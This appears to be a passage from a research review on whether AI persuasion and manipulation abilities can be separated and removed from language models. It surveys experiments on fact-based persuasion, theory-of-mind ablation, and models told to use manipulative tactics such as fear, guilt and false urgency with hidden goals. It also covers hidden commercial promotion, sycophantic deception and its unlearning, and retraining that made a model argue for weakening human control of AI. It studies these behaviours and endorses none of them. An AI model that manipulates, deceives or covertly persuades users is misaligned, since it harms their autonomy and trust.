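If models are persuasive because of how much information they produce, they should lose their advantage over people when they have to write at human speed. For some time, it was unclear whether they had this advantage. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between models and people, and much of the variation between studies depended on the setting and topic.

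Later models did better against stronger opponents. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which issues to argue, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Models still beat them by 4.6 points, and beat professional canvassers from a fundraising firm by 5.9 points. Then 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The practice narrowed the gap but did not close it.

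The coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words almost at once. When the team held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the models' advantage fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points, about twice as much as their ratings of how well the other side understood them.

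This strongly supports information as a cause, but the debaters' own figures complicate that conclusion. Coaching raised the number of claims they made by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of four or five. The slowed models made more than twice as many but were no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the debaters had other strengths that made up for making fewer.

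Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say they can't tell why more claims persuade better. Each claim might add a little persuasive force. A longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing them.

The last possibility would make removal less effective, because a model doesn't need true facts to produce a long list. In these conversations, inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate also had almost no correlation (0.05) with how far people felt that it had lied or made things up. A model that had lost its knowledge of a subject might therefore still persuade people with invented claims, if it still knew enough to make them plausible.

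### Opinions, actions and purchases

Nearly all of these results concern opinions, and people don't always act on them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, conversations with a model raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points.

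Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 points. Getting people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments raised it by 20.6. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies did best, at 23.7 points. In the first experiment, how much people said they had learned correlated at 0.87 with the change in their support for the petition, and at −0.15 with the effect on signing.

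The team suggest that changing minds and getting supporters to act are different tasks. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. Information may still help if it concerns the action itself. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues told Claude to explain what a donation to Save the Children would achieve, people gave 21 pence more out of a £1 bonus than a control group did. Canvassers who had raised money for the charity professionally got about 7 pence more. The experiment didn't compare this approach with others, so something other than the facts may have increased donations.

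The models' effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and no effect on giving remained after about four and a half months.

Hidden persuasion may work differently. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, people knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a test closer to hidden advertising. People chose a sponsored product 26.8% of the time when a chatbot simply listed those products first, 55.5% when it actively promoted them and they were clearly labelled, and 40.7% when it promoted them while hiding its intent. Hiding the intent reduced the chatbot's influence, but promotion was still much more effective than placement alone.

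None of these experiments tested scams or long relationships. A swindler posing as a bank's security department needs the victim to believe a false identity and act before checking it, and accurate facts about banking may be only a small part of that. The political conversations lasted minutes and were between strangers, while a companion chatbot might talk to the same lonely person every evening for a year. Facts could matter much less in such a relationship than affection or habit.

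### Facts as a forget set

The first question of the separability test is whether the ability comes from a small, identifiable part of the training text. Persuasion by facts clearly does not. The British experiments covered subjects including the economy, health care, education, defence, immigration and climate. A forget set containing the facts a model could use to argue about all of these would include much of the news, most government reports and a good part of any encyclopedia. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues' strictest biology filter removed about 8% of the training documents.

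A developer could choose a single subject instead, such as immigration, but anyone running an influence operation could then move on to another.

Narrow removal could also introduce a political bias. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn, in a comment quoted by Nature Asia, that persuasion by AI "can exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". Deleting the evidence that one side relies on would add another imbalance.

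Removing this knowledge would severely harm other abilities, which settles the second question. The knowledge that lets a model argue for a policy also lets it explain the policy or correct a mistake about it. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, describe experiments in which models talked people out of conspiracy theories. The experimenters attributed this partly to the models' familiarity with obscure versions of the theories and with the arguments against them. Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, welcomes the discovery that models persuade with facts. That is reasonable if the facts are true, because this kind of persuasion is often just good explanation.

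Removing only some of a model's knowledge might be worse than removing none. Among the open models in the British experiments, which all had the same post-training, the smaller ones made less accurate claims but were only slightly less persuasive. A model trained with a tenth of the computing was 1.83 points less persuasive. This is weak evidence, because size affects much more than knowledge, but it suggests that a developer could make a model a good deal less reliable without making it much less persuasive.

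The third question is whether the ability is hard to relearn. Text about public affairs, unlike text about specialist biology, is free and plentiful, so a user who can train the model further can easily find material.

The fourth question is relevant here because the user may not need to retrain the model at all. Political arguments are much easier to supply in the prompt than missing biological knowledge. A campaign against a new bypass will already have a leaflet with the traffic figures, the cost and the number of trees, and its organisers can paste it into the prompt.

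## Whether the ability to model a listener can be switched off separately

A campaign against a road bypass can give a model a list of arguments, but the model still has to choose the ones that will matter to a particular resident. One may worry about the cost and another about the trees. Choosing well requires theory of mind, the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or feels. If this ability depended on a separate part of the network, a developer could perhaps switch it off and leave a model that could state the facts but not tailor them to the listener.

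### What the ability does for a persuader

Psychologists often test theory of mind with a false-belief task. *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Tom, who drops his keys in a bowl by the door and goes for a run. While he is out, Mia moves them to a desk drawer. The question is where Tom will look first when he gets back. Answering "the bowl" requires separating where Tom believes the keys are from where they actually are.

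A car salesman relies on the same ability to model a listener whether he is honest or dishonest. Suppose a customer asks twice how far an electric car will go on one charge, and mentions that his mother lives 200 miles away. The salesman works out that the customer is afraid of running out of power and doesn't know about the chargers along the motorway. An honest salesman tells him about them, while a dishonest one notices that the customer also doesn't know how much range a battery loses in winter, and quotes the summer figure.

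The review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people also choose their words in ordinary conversation based on what they think their listeners know. A model without theory of mind would therefore be poor at teaching as well as at persuasion.

Some models can already use their ability to model a listener when they plan actions. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, gave six models 600 tasks in which they had to create beliefs in simulated characters by moving objects and sending people from room to room. For instance, to make a woman wrongly believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model can let her see it there, send her out and then move it. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. All the models were better at creating true beliefs than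 false ones, but both tasks require controlling what the character sees.

Models may not have a single, coherent ability to model a listener that a developer could remove. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, found that GPT-4o came close to human judgements on a simple test but failed a logically equivalent one, and that its predictions of what people would do were often inconsistent with its inferences about their mental states. Some failures have little to do with minds, because a model must also understand what a person can see to work out what that person believes. In one variation on the false-belief task, a character looks at a transparent bag, so she can see what is in it. Models often get this wrong, and *Understanding Large Language Models* reports that many such errors come from a poor grasp of the physical world.

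### Silencing the units that respond to other minds

Tsvilodub and colleagues investigated whether models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind as for pragmatic language, which means understanding what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. For example, a guest who says it's cold in here may want someone to close the window. The functional-integration hypothesis is that the two abilities share a substantial part of their mechanisms, while the functional-specialisation hypothesis is that they use different ones. If the integration hypothesis is correct, a developer who removed theory of mind from a model would also cause it to misread what its users were asking for.

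The team gave 48 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatic ones. The two scores correlated at 0.68, so differences in one account for a little under half of the variation in the other. Even after the team allowed for size and type of training, a model's theory-of-mind score predicted its pragmatic score better than its scores on grammar and basic inference did. Allowing for size matters because large models tend to do well on everything, which alone could produce such a correlation.

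They then looked inside 20 of the models with a method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists look for the brain regions involved in theory of mind by comparing activity while people read stories about false beliefs with activity while they read similar stories about such things as out-of-date photographs. The team used GPT-5 to write 1,400 short items of both kinds. In one pair, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to one euro and Ben angrily rejects it. Both items tell this story, but one ends with a question about what Ben believes about Nora and the other with a question about how much money he will have.

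A unit, in this work, is one of the numbers that a layer of the network passes on to the next. The team recorded each unit's value just before the model had to answer, and compared the two kinds of item with a standard test statistic. For unpaired items it is

t = (m_T − m_C) / √(s_T²/n_T + s_C²/n_C),

where m is the unit's average value, s² its variance and n the number of items, for theory-of-mind items (T) and control items (C). A value of t far from zero means that the unit behaves differently when the question concerns somebody's mind. The team selected the units with a significant difference, up to a limit of 1% of all units, set them to zero and tested the model again.

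Setting any part of a network to zero might lower its scores, so a drop alone would not link the selected units to theory of mind. As a control, the team also zeroed an equal number of units whose responses differed least between the two kinds of item. The table gives the average drops on the scale of the team's statistical model, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Ability tested | Drop after silencing the selected units | Extra drop compared with the control ablation |
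|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind | 0.25 (0.14 to 0.35) | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.11) |
| Pragmatic language | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.39) | 0.07 (0.02 to 0.12) |
| Grammar and basic inference | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | – |

Performance on both theory of mind and pragmatic language fell more than in the control ablation, which silenced the least responsive units, as the integration hypothesis predicts. But the control seems to have done about three-quarters as much damage, so most of the loss was not specific to the units the team had picked out.

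The result for grammar and basic inference is also weaker than it looks. Its interval includes zero, so there was no credible drop, but it also includes a drop as large as the one in theory of mind. The effect on pragmatic language was not credibly larger than the effect on these two tests.

In some of the models, the team also tested entity tracking, the ability to follow what happens to the things a text mentions. Silencing the selected units lowered entity-tracking scores about as much as theory-of-mind scores, and lowered scores on other tests less consistently. Theory-of-mind questions can require entity tracking too, since a model that loses track of Tom's keys can't correctly answer where Tom thinks they are.

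The effect also depended on how the team selected the units. Ablation clearly did more harm than the control only for units selected with items about false beliefs and economic games. The team was puzzled that items about what a speaker meant to communicate did not identify such units, since those items seem closest to pragmatic language.

### A thousandth of a percent of the weights

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, looked for individual weights instead of units, and found that disturbing as little as 0.001% of them could damage theory of mind. In a model with 8 billion weights, that is about 80,000. They scored each weight by how strongly it affects the model's errors on theory-of-mind questions:

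Fᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ (∂ℓₖ/∂θᵢ)².

Here ℓₖ is the loss on question k, θᵢ is the weight and n is the number of questions. A high score means a small change to the weight would change the loss a lot.

Disturbing the highest-scoring weights damaged theory of mind but also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. So the team computed the same scores on general web text and excluded the weights that mattered most there. They replaced each remaining high-scoring weight with the average of the undisturbed weights in the same part of the network. The table shows results for some of the models. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

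| Model | Theory of mind before (%) | After (%) | Perplexity before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.6 | 42.9 | 7.82 | 7.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6 | 50.9 | 6.25 | 6.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.7 | 49.0 | 6.14 | 7.46 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66.9 | 43.4 | 6.85 | 8.12 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 61.8 | 63.4 | 7.77 | 7.67 |

Disturbing the same number of weights at random had almost no effect, so these weights matter. Of the 14 models other than Jamba, 13 lost between 6 and 23 points. Perplexity hardly changed in several of them, though it rose by about a fifth in Llama 3 8B. The losses are probably somewhat exaggerated, because the team tried many fractions of the weights on each model and reported the one that harmed theory of mind most.

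The damage went well beyond theory of mind, even though the team had excluded the weights most important for language. Most of the altered models did significantly worse at repeating a passage word for word, especially a long one. Most also scored lower on a general exam covering 57 subjects, with larger drops on moral scenarios and logical fallacies than on mathematics or global facts.

Judging by their theory-of-mind scores, the models seem to have had trouble following the stories. In one set of tests, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". After the disturbance, Llama 3.1 8B's score fell only from 68.5% to 67% on the stories in which she believes the label, but from 94.5% to 69% on those in which she has learned the truth. A model that had lost only the ability to represent false beliefs should have done much worse on the first group of stories and about as well as before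 on the second.

Wu and colleagues trace the damage to the way these models keep track of word order. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier words to later ones. It computes a list of numbers called a query for the current word and another called a key for each earlier word, and takes most of its information from the words whose keys best match the query. Rotary positional encoding brings word order into this comparison. It splits each list into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a flat surface, and turns the arrow through an angle

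θ(p, m) = p · B^(−2m/d),

where p is the word's position in the text, m is the number of the pair, d is the length of the list and B is a large constant. Since the query and the key both turn, how well they match depends on how far apart the two words are. Early pairs turn quickly from one word to the next, and later pairs turn slowly.

In models with rotary position encoding, activity is strongest in a few pairs of dimensions, generally those that rotate slowly, and the sensitive weights feed those same pairs. Disturbing these weights made the queries match the first token's key less well. Attention heads normally put their spare attention on that token, which is called an attention sink, and in one layer more than 30% of these sinks shifted. One head that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" began attending to commas. A model in this state has trouble finding the right earlier word,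 and understanding a false-belief story depends almost entirely on finding it.

Jamba was the only model in the study without rotary encoding. The team found no small set of weights that, when changed, damaged its theory of mind, and its score rose slightly. Since Jamba did about as well as the others on the tests, theory of mind can't depend on such a set of weights. The sensitive weights in the other models seem to be part of how models with rotary encoding track position in a text.

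### How a model keeps track of who knows what

Other researchers have followed the computation through the network. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, used stories in which two people in a restaurant each fill a container without seeing what the other does. Suppose Bob fills his with beer and Carla fills hers with coffee, and the question is what Carla believes her container holds. Llama 3 70B finds the answer in four steps:

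1. It attaches a label to each person, container and drink that records whether it came first or second in the story.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the labels of the person and the container that go with it.
3. When it reaches the question, it copies the labels of Carla and her container and looks back for the drink stored with matching ones. This yields the drink's own label, "second", but not yet the word "coffee".
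4. It uses that label to look back again and fetch the word.

The team call each of these retrievals a lookback. To check the last step, they ran the model on another story, with different drinks and the order reversed, where the right answer was "tea". They copied the activity at the final token of that run into the original run, where the right answer was "coffee". When they copied it from the middle layers, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. This makes sense if those layers carried only the label "first", which picks out the beer in the original story. When they copied it from later layers, the model answered "tea", because by those layers it had already fetched the word in the other run.

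If the story adds that Bob can see what Carla does, the model uses a further lookback to include Carla's actions in the beliefs it attributes to Bob. Only this step concerns what a character can know. The other steps store and retrieve facts about things in a text, and Prakash and colleagues regard them as basic to how models reason about whatever is in the prompt.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, tested more directly whether models have a dedicated mechanism for tracking beliefs. In one of their stories, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and drives off, and then the owner moves it to Juniper Lane. In a matching story without Alice's belief, a photographer takes a picture of the truck before it moves, and the model is asked where the truck is in the picture. They also used short Python programs.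 If a program makes a separate copy of a list and then changes the original, the copy keeps the old values, but if it only gives the list a second name, both names refer to the changed list. In all three cases, the model has to tell whether a record still matches the current state of things.

To measure how much each of the 1,920 attention heads in Qwen 2.5 14B contributed, they replaced its output on one prompt with its output on a matching one. Heads in the middle layers detected whether the record was out of date, and largely different heads in later layers retrieved the answer. The detecting heads were much the same in every case, and their effects on belief stories correlated at 0.76 with their effects on photograph stories and 0.87 with their effects on code.

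Next, the team pushed the activity of 22 of these heads in the direction that marks an out-of-date record. The direction found from photographs changed the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than the direction found from beliefs did. The direction found from code had about 75% of that effect. A developer who disabled these heads to stop a model tracking beliefs would probably also make it worse at debugging Python.

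The overlap was partial. When the team pushed the model's answers about code, the direction taken from belief stories had only 36% of the effect of the direction taken from code. Sahin and colleagues don't rule out that other circuits deal only with beliefs. They also tested only simple factual beliefs, not desires or intentions, and a salesman needs to know what the customer wants as well as what he thinks.

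### What switching it off would cost

These results give some support to the idea that theory of mind can be removed separately. If it were spread evenly through a network, silencing the selected units would impair it no more than silencing others, and disturbing a few thousandths of a percent of the weights would have very little effect. Some related tendencies can also change separately from theory of mind. Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) found in *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* that undoing the effect of safety training made models more likely to attribute minds to themselves and to machines, with no significant change in their theory-of-mind scores.

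But a small part can be essential to an ability without being specific to it. Removing a small fuse stops an oven from working, along with everything else on the circuit. In the work on units, weights and attention heads, researchers who looked for wider effects found them in entity tracking, copying, exam scores, photographs and code. The ability to model a listener therefore probably relies on shared machinery, although researchers using a finer method might still find something specific to beliefs.

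Filtering the training text would not solve the problem. Novels, letters, court reports and jokes are full of people who act on what they believe, and removing all such material would leave very little text to train on. Anyone who wanted to teach the ability again could also find the same material easily.

*A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) lists unlearning among the promising ways to keep the benefits of theory of mind while reducing its risks, but doesn't test it. The risks are real, since models can infer a writer's age and education from ordinary text. Unlearning is difficult here because it would have to separate two uses of the same ability. An honest salesman and a dishonest one, for example, make the same inference about a customer.

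A recent experiment on deception suggests how that might go. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) studied two models that answered correctly when asked neutrally but often agreed with a user's false claim when told to please the user. One method trained the models to respond under pressure exactly as they would without it. Deception fell from 50% to 2.5% in one model and from 67% to 0.7% in the other, and scores in school mathematics and general knowledge barely changed.

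But the models had also learned to ignore the context. When asked to keep 30 secrets, such as a surprise for a friend, each model kept only 2, down from 27 and 28. General tests showed no sign of this loss, so it is not very reassuring either that the work on silenced units found no credible drop in grammar.

Tang and Khanna largely solved this problem. They had the models acknowledge the pressure in their reasoning before answering honestly, and added examples of legitimate instructions, including instructions to keep secrets, to the retain set. Deception stayed below 3%, and the models kept 25 and 28 secrets. A developer can remove one harmful use of a social ability and protect the others if the retain set covers them well enough. Covering them was feasible for one kind of lie, but theory of mind has legitimate uses in almost every conversation. Ten steps of training on deceptive answers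 also undid most of the removal. The removal changed how often the models deceived people, but they could still understand what the user wanted to hear.

### Persuading without working out the listener

The studies that disabled or traced theory of mind scored answers to questions. They didn't measure persuasion, so they don't show how much less persuasive a model would become without theory of mind.

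*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence, from a game in which a persuader has to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target doesn't know all the effects of the proposals. It will choose the persuader's proposal if it learns two particular facts, but a different one if it learns everything. The persuader therefore has to work out what the target knows and values, then reveal some facts and hold back others. In some games the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in others it had to ask or infer.

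The first target was a computer program that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's model o3 did very well when it could see what the target knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find this out. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases. When the targets were people, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, significantly so when it could see the information. Moore and colleagues suggest that rhetoric works on people even when the persuader has not planned around what they think. This fits the British experiments, in which tailoring a message to the participant added less than half a point.

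So a developer might remove much of a model's theory of mind and still have a persuasive model. The experiment can't settle this, because o3 did not lack theory of mind entirely. It could use a description of the target's knowledge and values very well, and failed mainly at getting that information through conversation. A user who already knows the listener could make up for that weakness by describing the listener in the prompt. A description wouldn't help a model that could no longer keep track of who believes what, but such a model would also struggle to follow a story or a long set of instructions.

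## Manipulative tactics: how often models use them, whether they work and where they show inside the model

The ability to model a listener is hard to remove because honest and dishonest persuaders both rely on it. Manipulative tactics look like a better target, since few people would miss a model's ability to invent deadlines or make someone feel guilty without cause. But a developer would first have to find the tactics in the training text or inside the model, and removing them would make the model less persuasive only if they work.

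### Eight tactics that also appear in ordinary writing

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied eight manipulative cues, which are signs in a reply that a model is using a particular tactic. They chose the cues from El-Sayed and colleagues' work after asking experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics which cues most threaten people's freedom to make up their own minds.

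| Cue | Meaning | Where it also turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | Making people feel that they have done wrong, or would do wrong by not acting | A grandmother in a novel who complains that nobody visits |
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerating a real danger or inventing one | A ghost story |
| Othering and maligning | Giving an out-group bad qualities or blaming it unfairly | Football songs about a rival club |
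| Doubt in one's environment | Making people distrust those around them, the news or institutions | A detective's warning that any of the guests may be lying |
| Doubt in one's perception | Making people question their own memory, judgement or abilities | A husband in a farce who insists that his wife imagined the noise |
| False promises | Offering a reward that will very probably never come | A penniless suitor in a comic opera who promises a castle |
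| Social conformity pressure | Pushing people to fit in with a person, a group or society | "Everyone else is bringing a dish" |
| False urgency or scarcity | Rushing a decision with a deadline or a limited supply | A shop sign about the last three coats |

All eight are common in conversation, advertising and fiction. A filter that removed every example would also remove much of literature, and a model trained on the rest might not recognise a swindle when a user described one.

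### What happened when researchers told a model to use them

In nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India considered a public policy, an investment or a choice between two food supplements. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and was instructed to use manipulative cues. Others talked to the same model with the same hidden goal, but it was instead instructed not to deceive them. The rest turned over cards that gave mostly one side of the argument. Everyone rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after.

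Akbulut and colleagues counted the cues only in the public policy experiments. They found at least one in 30.3% of the model's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and othering were the most common. Another test, DarkBench, found manipulative patterns in about half of its conversations with 14 models, according to *AI Watchdog* (2026). But DarkBench also covers patterns such as flattery and attempts to keep the user talking, and its figure counts whole conversations instead of single replies.

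The table shows how many people changed their beliefs. A belief was "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already leaned the right way moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. People "changed sides" if they started on the other side and crossed the middle.

| Outcome | Cards (%) | Hidden goal only (%) | Told to manipulate (%) | Significant difference between the two AI groups |
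|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 | No |
| Policy: changed sides | 31 | 46 | 49 | No |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 | Yes |
| Finance: changed sides | 35 | 62 | 65 | No |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 | Yes |
| Health: changed sides | 46 | 41 | 55 | Yes |

In public policy, the rate of manipulative cues more than tripled when the model was instructed to manipulate, but this did not significantly change what people believed, although the experiment could have missed a difference of several points. The instructions seem to have mattered more in finance and most in health. The experiments also included six measures of what people did, such as whether they signed a petition or gave up part of a bonus payment, and the two AI groups did not differ significantly on any of them.

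The health result may have little to do with tactics. Nobody counted the cues in those conversations, and people found the model less knowledgeable and less helpful when it had only a hidden goal than when it was instructed to manipulate. Its knowledge ratings were 2.78 and 3.32 out of 5, respectively. These ratings hardly differed in public policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that built-in caution about health may have made the model less engaging, and with only a hidden goal it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

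They also compared the results of conversations with and without particular cues. People were less likely to adopt the model's view or act on it after the model appealed to guilt or fear. They were more likely to change their beliefs after it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. The team didn't correct for the number of comparisons, so some of these links may be due to chance. The model also determined when each cue was used. If it appealed to fear mainly when people were already resisting, those appeals would appear to backfire even if they helped a little.

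A model that had lost these tactics might manipulate people less often. That would have some value on El-Sayed and colleagues' view, because they consider the process of manipulation harmful even when it fails. But the model would probably persuade people about as well as before, at least about politics, where cutting the rate of cues from 30.3% to 8.8% made no detectable difference. There is little reason to expect that removing the rest would change much.

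The rate also probably doesn't depend much on what the model knows. Akbulut and colleagues simulated more conversations about public policy, with a language model playing the participant. When the tested model's task was to help the participant decide, 1.9% of its replies contained a cue. This rose to 22.3% when the model had a hidden goal and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate, though it knew the same tactics in all three cases. If the tactics were removed, a user could easily teach them again, because definitions of all eight fit on a page and a model that understands guilt needs little more explanation.

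### Labellers disagree about what counts

To filter manipulative tactics out of the training text, a developer would need a classifier trained on labelled examples of them. O'Brien and colleagues could obtain such examples for biology because people broadly agree on whether a document is about viruses, but people agree much less on what counts as manipulation.

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to label the cues. On clear examples, its labels matched experts' labels 94.8% of the time. The team also built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the labeller had flagged. On these, the model agreed with human labellers only 57.3% of the time, and the humans found no cue in about 30% of the replies it flagged.

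The humans did not agree with each other either. The team asked experts to label a small sample of the hard replies and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the language model, and −0.046, slightly worse than chance, between the experts and ordinary people.

Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, had trouble with what looks like an easier question. They wanted to know whether a persuader was appealing to logic, to emotion or to credibility, without asking whether the appeal was fair. They compared GPT-4's labels with those of a human annotator, using Cohen's kappa:

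κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is how often the two labellers agree and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. The result was 0.33. If all three labels were equally common, two people labelling at random would agree a third of the time, and a kappa of 0.33 would mean that they agreed about 55% of the time. When the question was whether the persuasion had succeeded, GPT-4's labels reached a kappa of 0.80 in a check of 50 conversations from another collection. It seems to be much easier to tell whether persuasion worked than to say how the persuader did it.

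Inconsistent labels make any filter less reliable, because a classifier trained on them reproduces the inconsistency. A developer could remove only the passages that every labeller calls manipulative, but most of the subtle examples would remain. Removing everything that any labeller objects to would take out sermons, charity appeals, warnings about smoking and many novels.

Better labellers would help only up to a point, because manipulation, like flattery, often can't be identified from the words alone. An email saying that an offer ends on Friday creates false urgency only if the offer is still open on Saturday.

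### Reading persuasion from a model's activity

If the text doesn't reveal the tactics clearly enough, a model's internal activity might. Researchers often look for information there with a linear probe, a small classifier that they train on the activity while leaving the model itself unchanged. Jaipersaud and colleagues used

p = softmax(W·h + b),

where h is the list of numbers that represents the model's activity at one point in a text. The matrix W has a row for each possible answer, such as "persuaded" and "not persuaded". Multiplying a row by h gives that answer a score, and b adjusts the scores up or down. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training finds values of W and b that give the correct answers a high probability. Each row of W can be thought of as a direction, and the probe measures how far the activity points that way.

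They trained probes on a model with 3 billion weights, using only about 100 invented conversations for each possible answer. One probe estimated whether the listener had been persuaded, another identified the persuader's strategy, and five more estimated traits of the listener's personality. They tested the probes on conversations from other sources.

In conversations between AI agents, the probe for success separated successful attempts from failed ones perfectly by the second-to-last turn. In conversations where one person asked another to give to charity, it did best around the middle, when people usually say whether they will donate. In one of these charity conversations, its estimate dropped sharply when the listener refused but rose again at "Have a nice day!", apparently because it scored politeness as a sign of success.

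Results for strategy and personality were weaker. The strategy probe's labels were closer to a GPT-4.1 model's labels than the small model's own answers were when it was asked directly. But labellers agree poorly on strategy, so matching another model is modest evidence that the probe was right. No method was consistently best on personality, which is unsurprising because it is hard to judge traits such as introversion from a few polite messages about a charity.

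The model in this experiment was reading other people's conversations, not trying to persuade anyone. The probes detected information the model had encoded about those conversations, so they don't reveal what it would use if it tried to persuade someone itself. The results therefore don't show that a developer could remove a tactic by finding its direction and deleting it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the insides of models, lists as a general weakness of probes that they detect information without establishing that the model uses it.

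### Pushing a model along a direction

Steering, which pushes a model's activity along a direction as it writes, tests whether the direction affects what the model does. For character traits, researchers often use persona vectors, a technique from 2025. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, describe the procedure. The researcher has the model answer questions with instructions to show the trait, and again with instructions not to, and subtracts the average activity in one case from the average in the other:

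v = mean(h with the trait) − mean(h without it).

To steer the model, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector while the model writes:

h_new = h + α·v.

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one should weaken it.

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) used this method to find out what makes a model try to persuade people without being asked. Their test had 600 claims, some harmless and some harmful. A simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, and another model judged whether the reply tried to convince the user of it. They steered Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, towards being evil, flattering or prone to making things up. They also built a vector for persuasion from 36 pairs of replies, each with one reply that tried to persuade and one that didn't.

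None of the vectors reliably increased persuasion, even though the steered models did show the traits. Steering at a single layer towards making things up raised the rate of attempted persuasion on conspiracy theories from 24% to 28%, but on most topics the steered models tried to persuade slightly less often than they had without steering. Steering at every layer gave similarly mixed results. The persuasion vector did no better than the others, although the team had built it from examples in the test itself.

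Further training had much stronger effects. Chang and colleagues trained the model to produce about 1,000 arguments on uncontroversial claims, leaving out any that were deliberately deceptive. The rate at which it tried to persuade people of conspiracy theories rose from 23% to 59%. The rate rose from 25% to 33% for claims about weakening human control of AI, and from 0% to 4% for plainly harmful claims. In one example, a user wrote that kidnapping and torture are wrong. The original model agreed, while the retrained one replied that extreme measures might sometimes be necessary.

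The experiment used one small model and one set of arguments, and it counted attempts to persuade, not successes. It tested only whether persuasion could be strengthened, so it can't rule out that steering in the opposite direction would weaken it. Even so, the result is unfavorable on the third question of the separability test, whether the ability is hard to relearn. Even if a developer removed every manipulative text, a company's training on honest sales arguments might still make the model push harmful ideas. However, the experiment changed the model's propensity to persuade, not necessarily its capability.

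### Why a readable direction is not a removable store

A direction can be useful for detecting a behaviour without playing much part in causing it. Unplugging a car's speedometer removes the reading, but the car goes just as fast. The corresponding operation in a model is

h_new = h − (v·h)·v,

where v has length one. After this, the activity has no component along v, so a probe that looks only in that direction finds nothing. But the same information may also lie along other directions, and later layers can work it out again from the rest of the text. Atil and colleagues' toxicity directions, which usually had little in common from one layer to the next, suggest that this is a real difficulty.

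Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, directly compared reading and steering. In a model with 8 billion weights, they looked for directions that mark deception, high-stakes situations, and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth). They calculated one kind of direction by subtracting averages, as for a persona vector, and another by training a classifier to separate the examples.

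For deception and high stakes, the classifier's direction was better for detecting the behaviour, and the difference between averages was better for steering. For sycophancy it was the other way round. The layer where steering worked best could come well before the layer where detection worked best. A developer therefore can't assume that removing the direction that detects manipulation most accurately will have the most effect.

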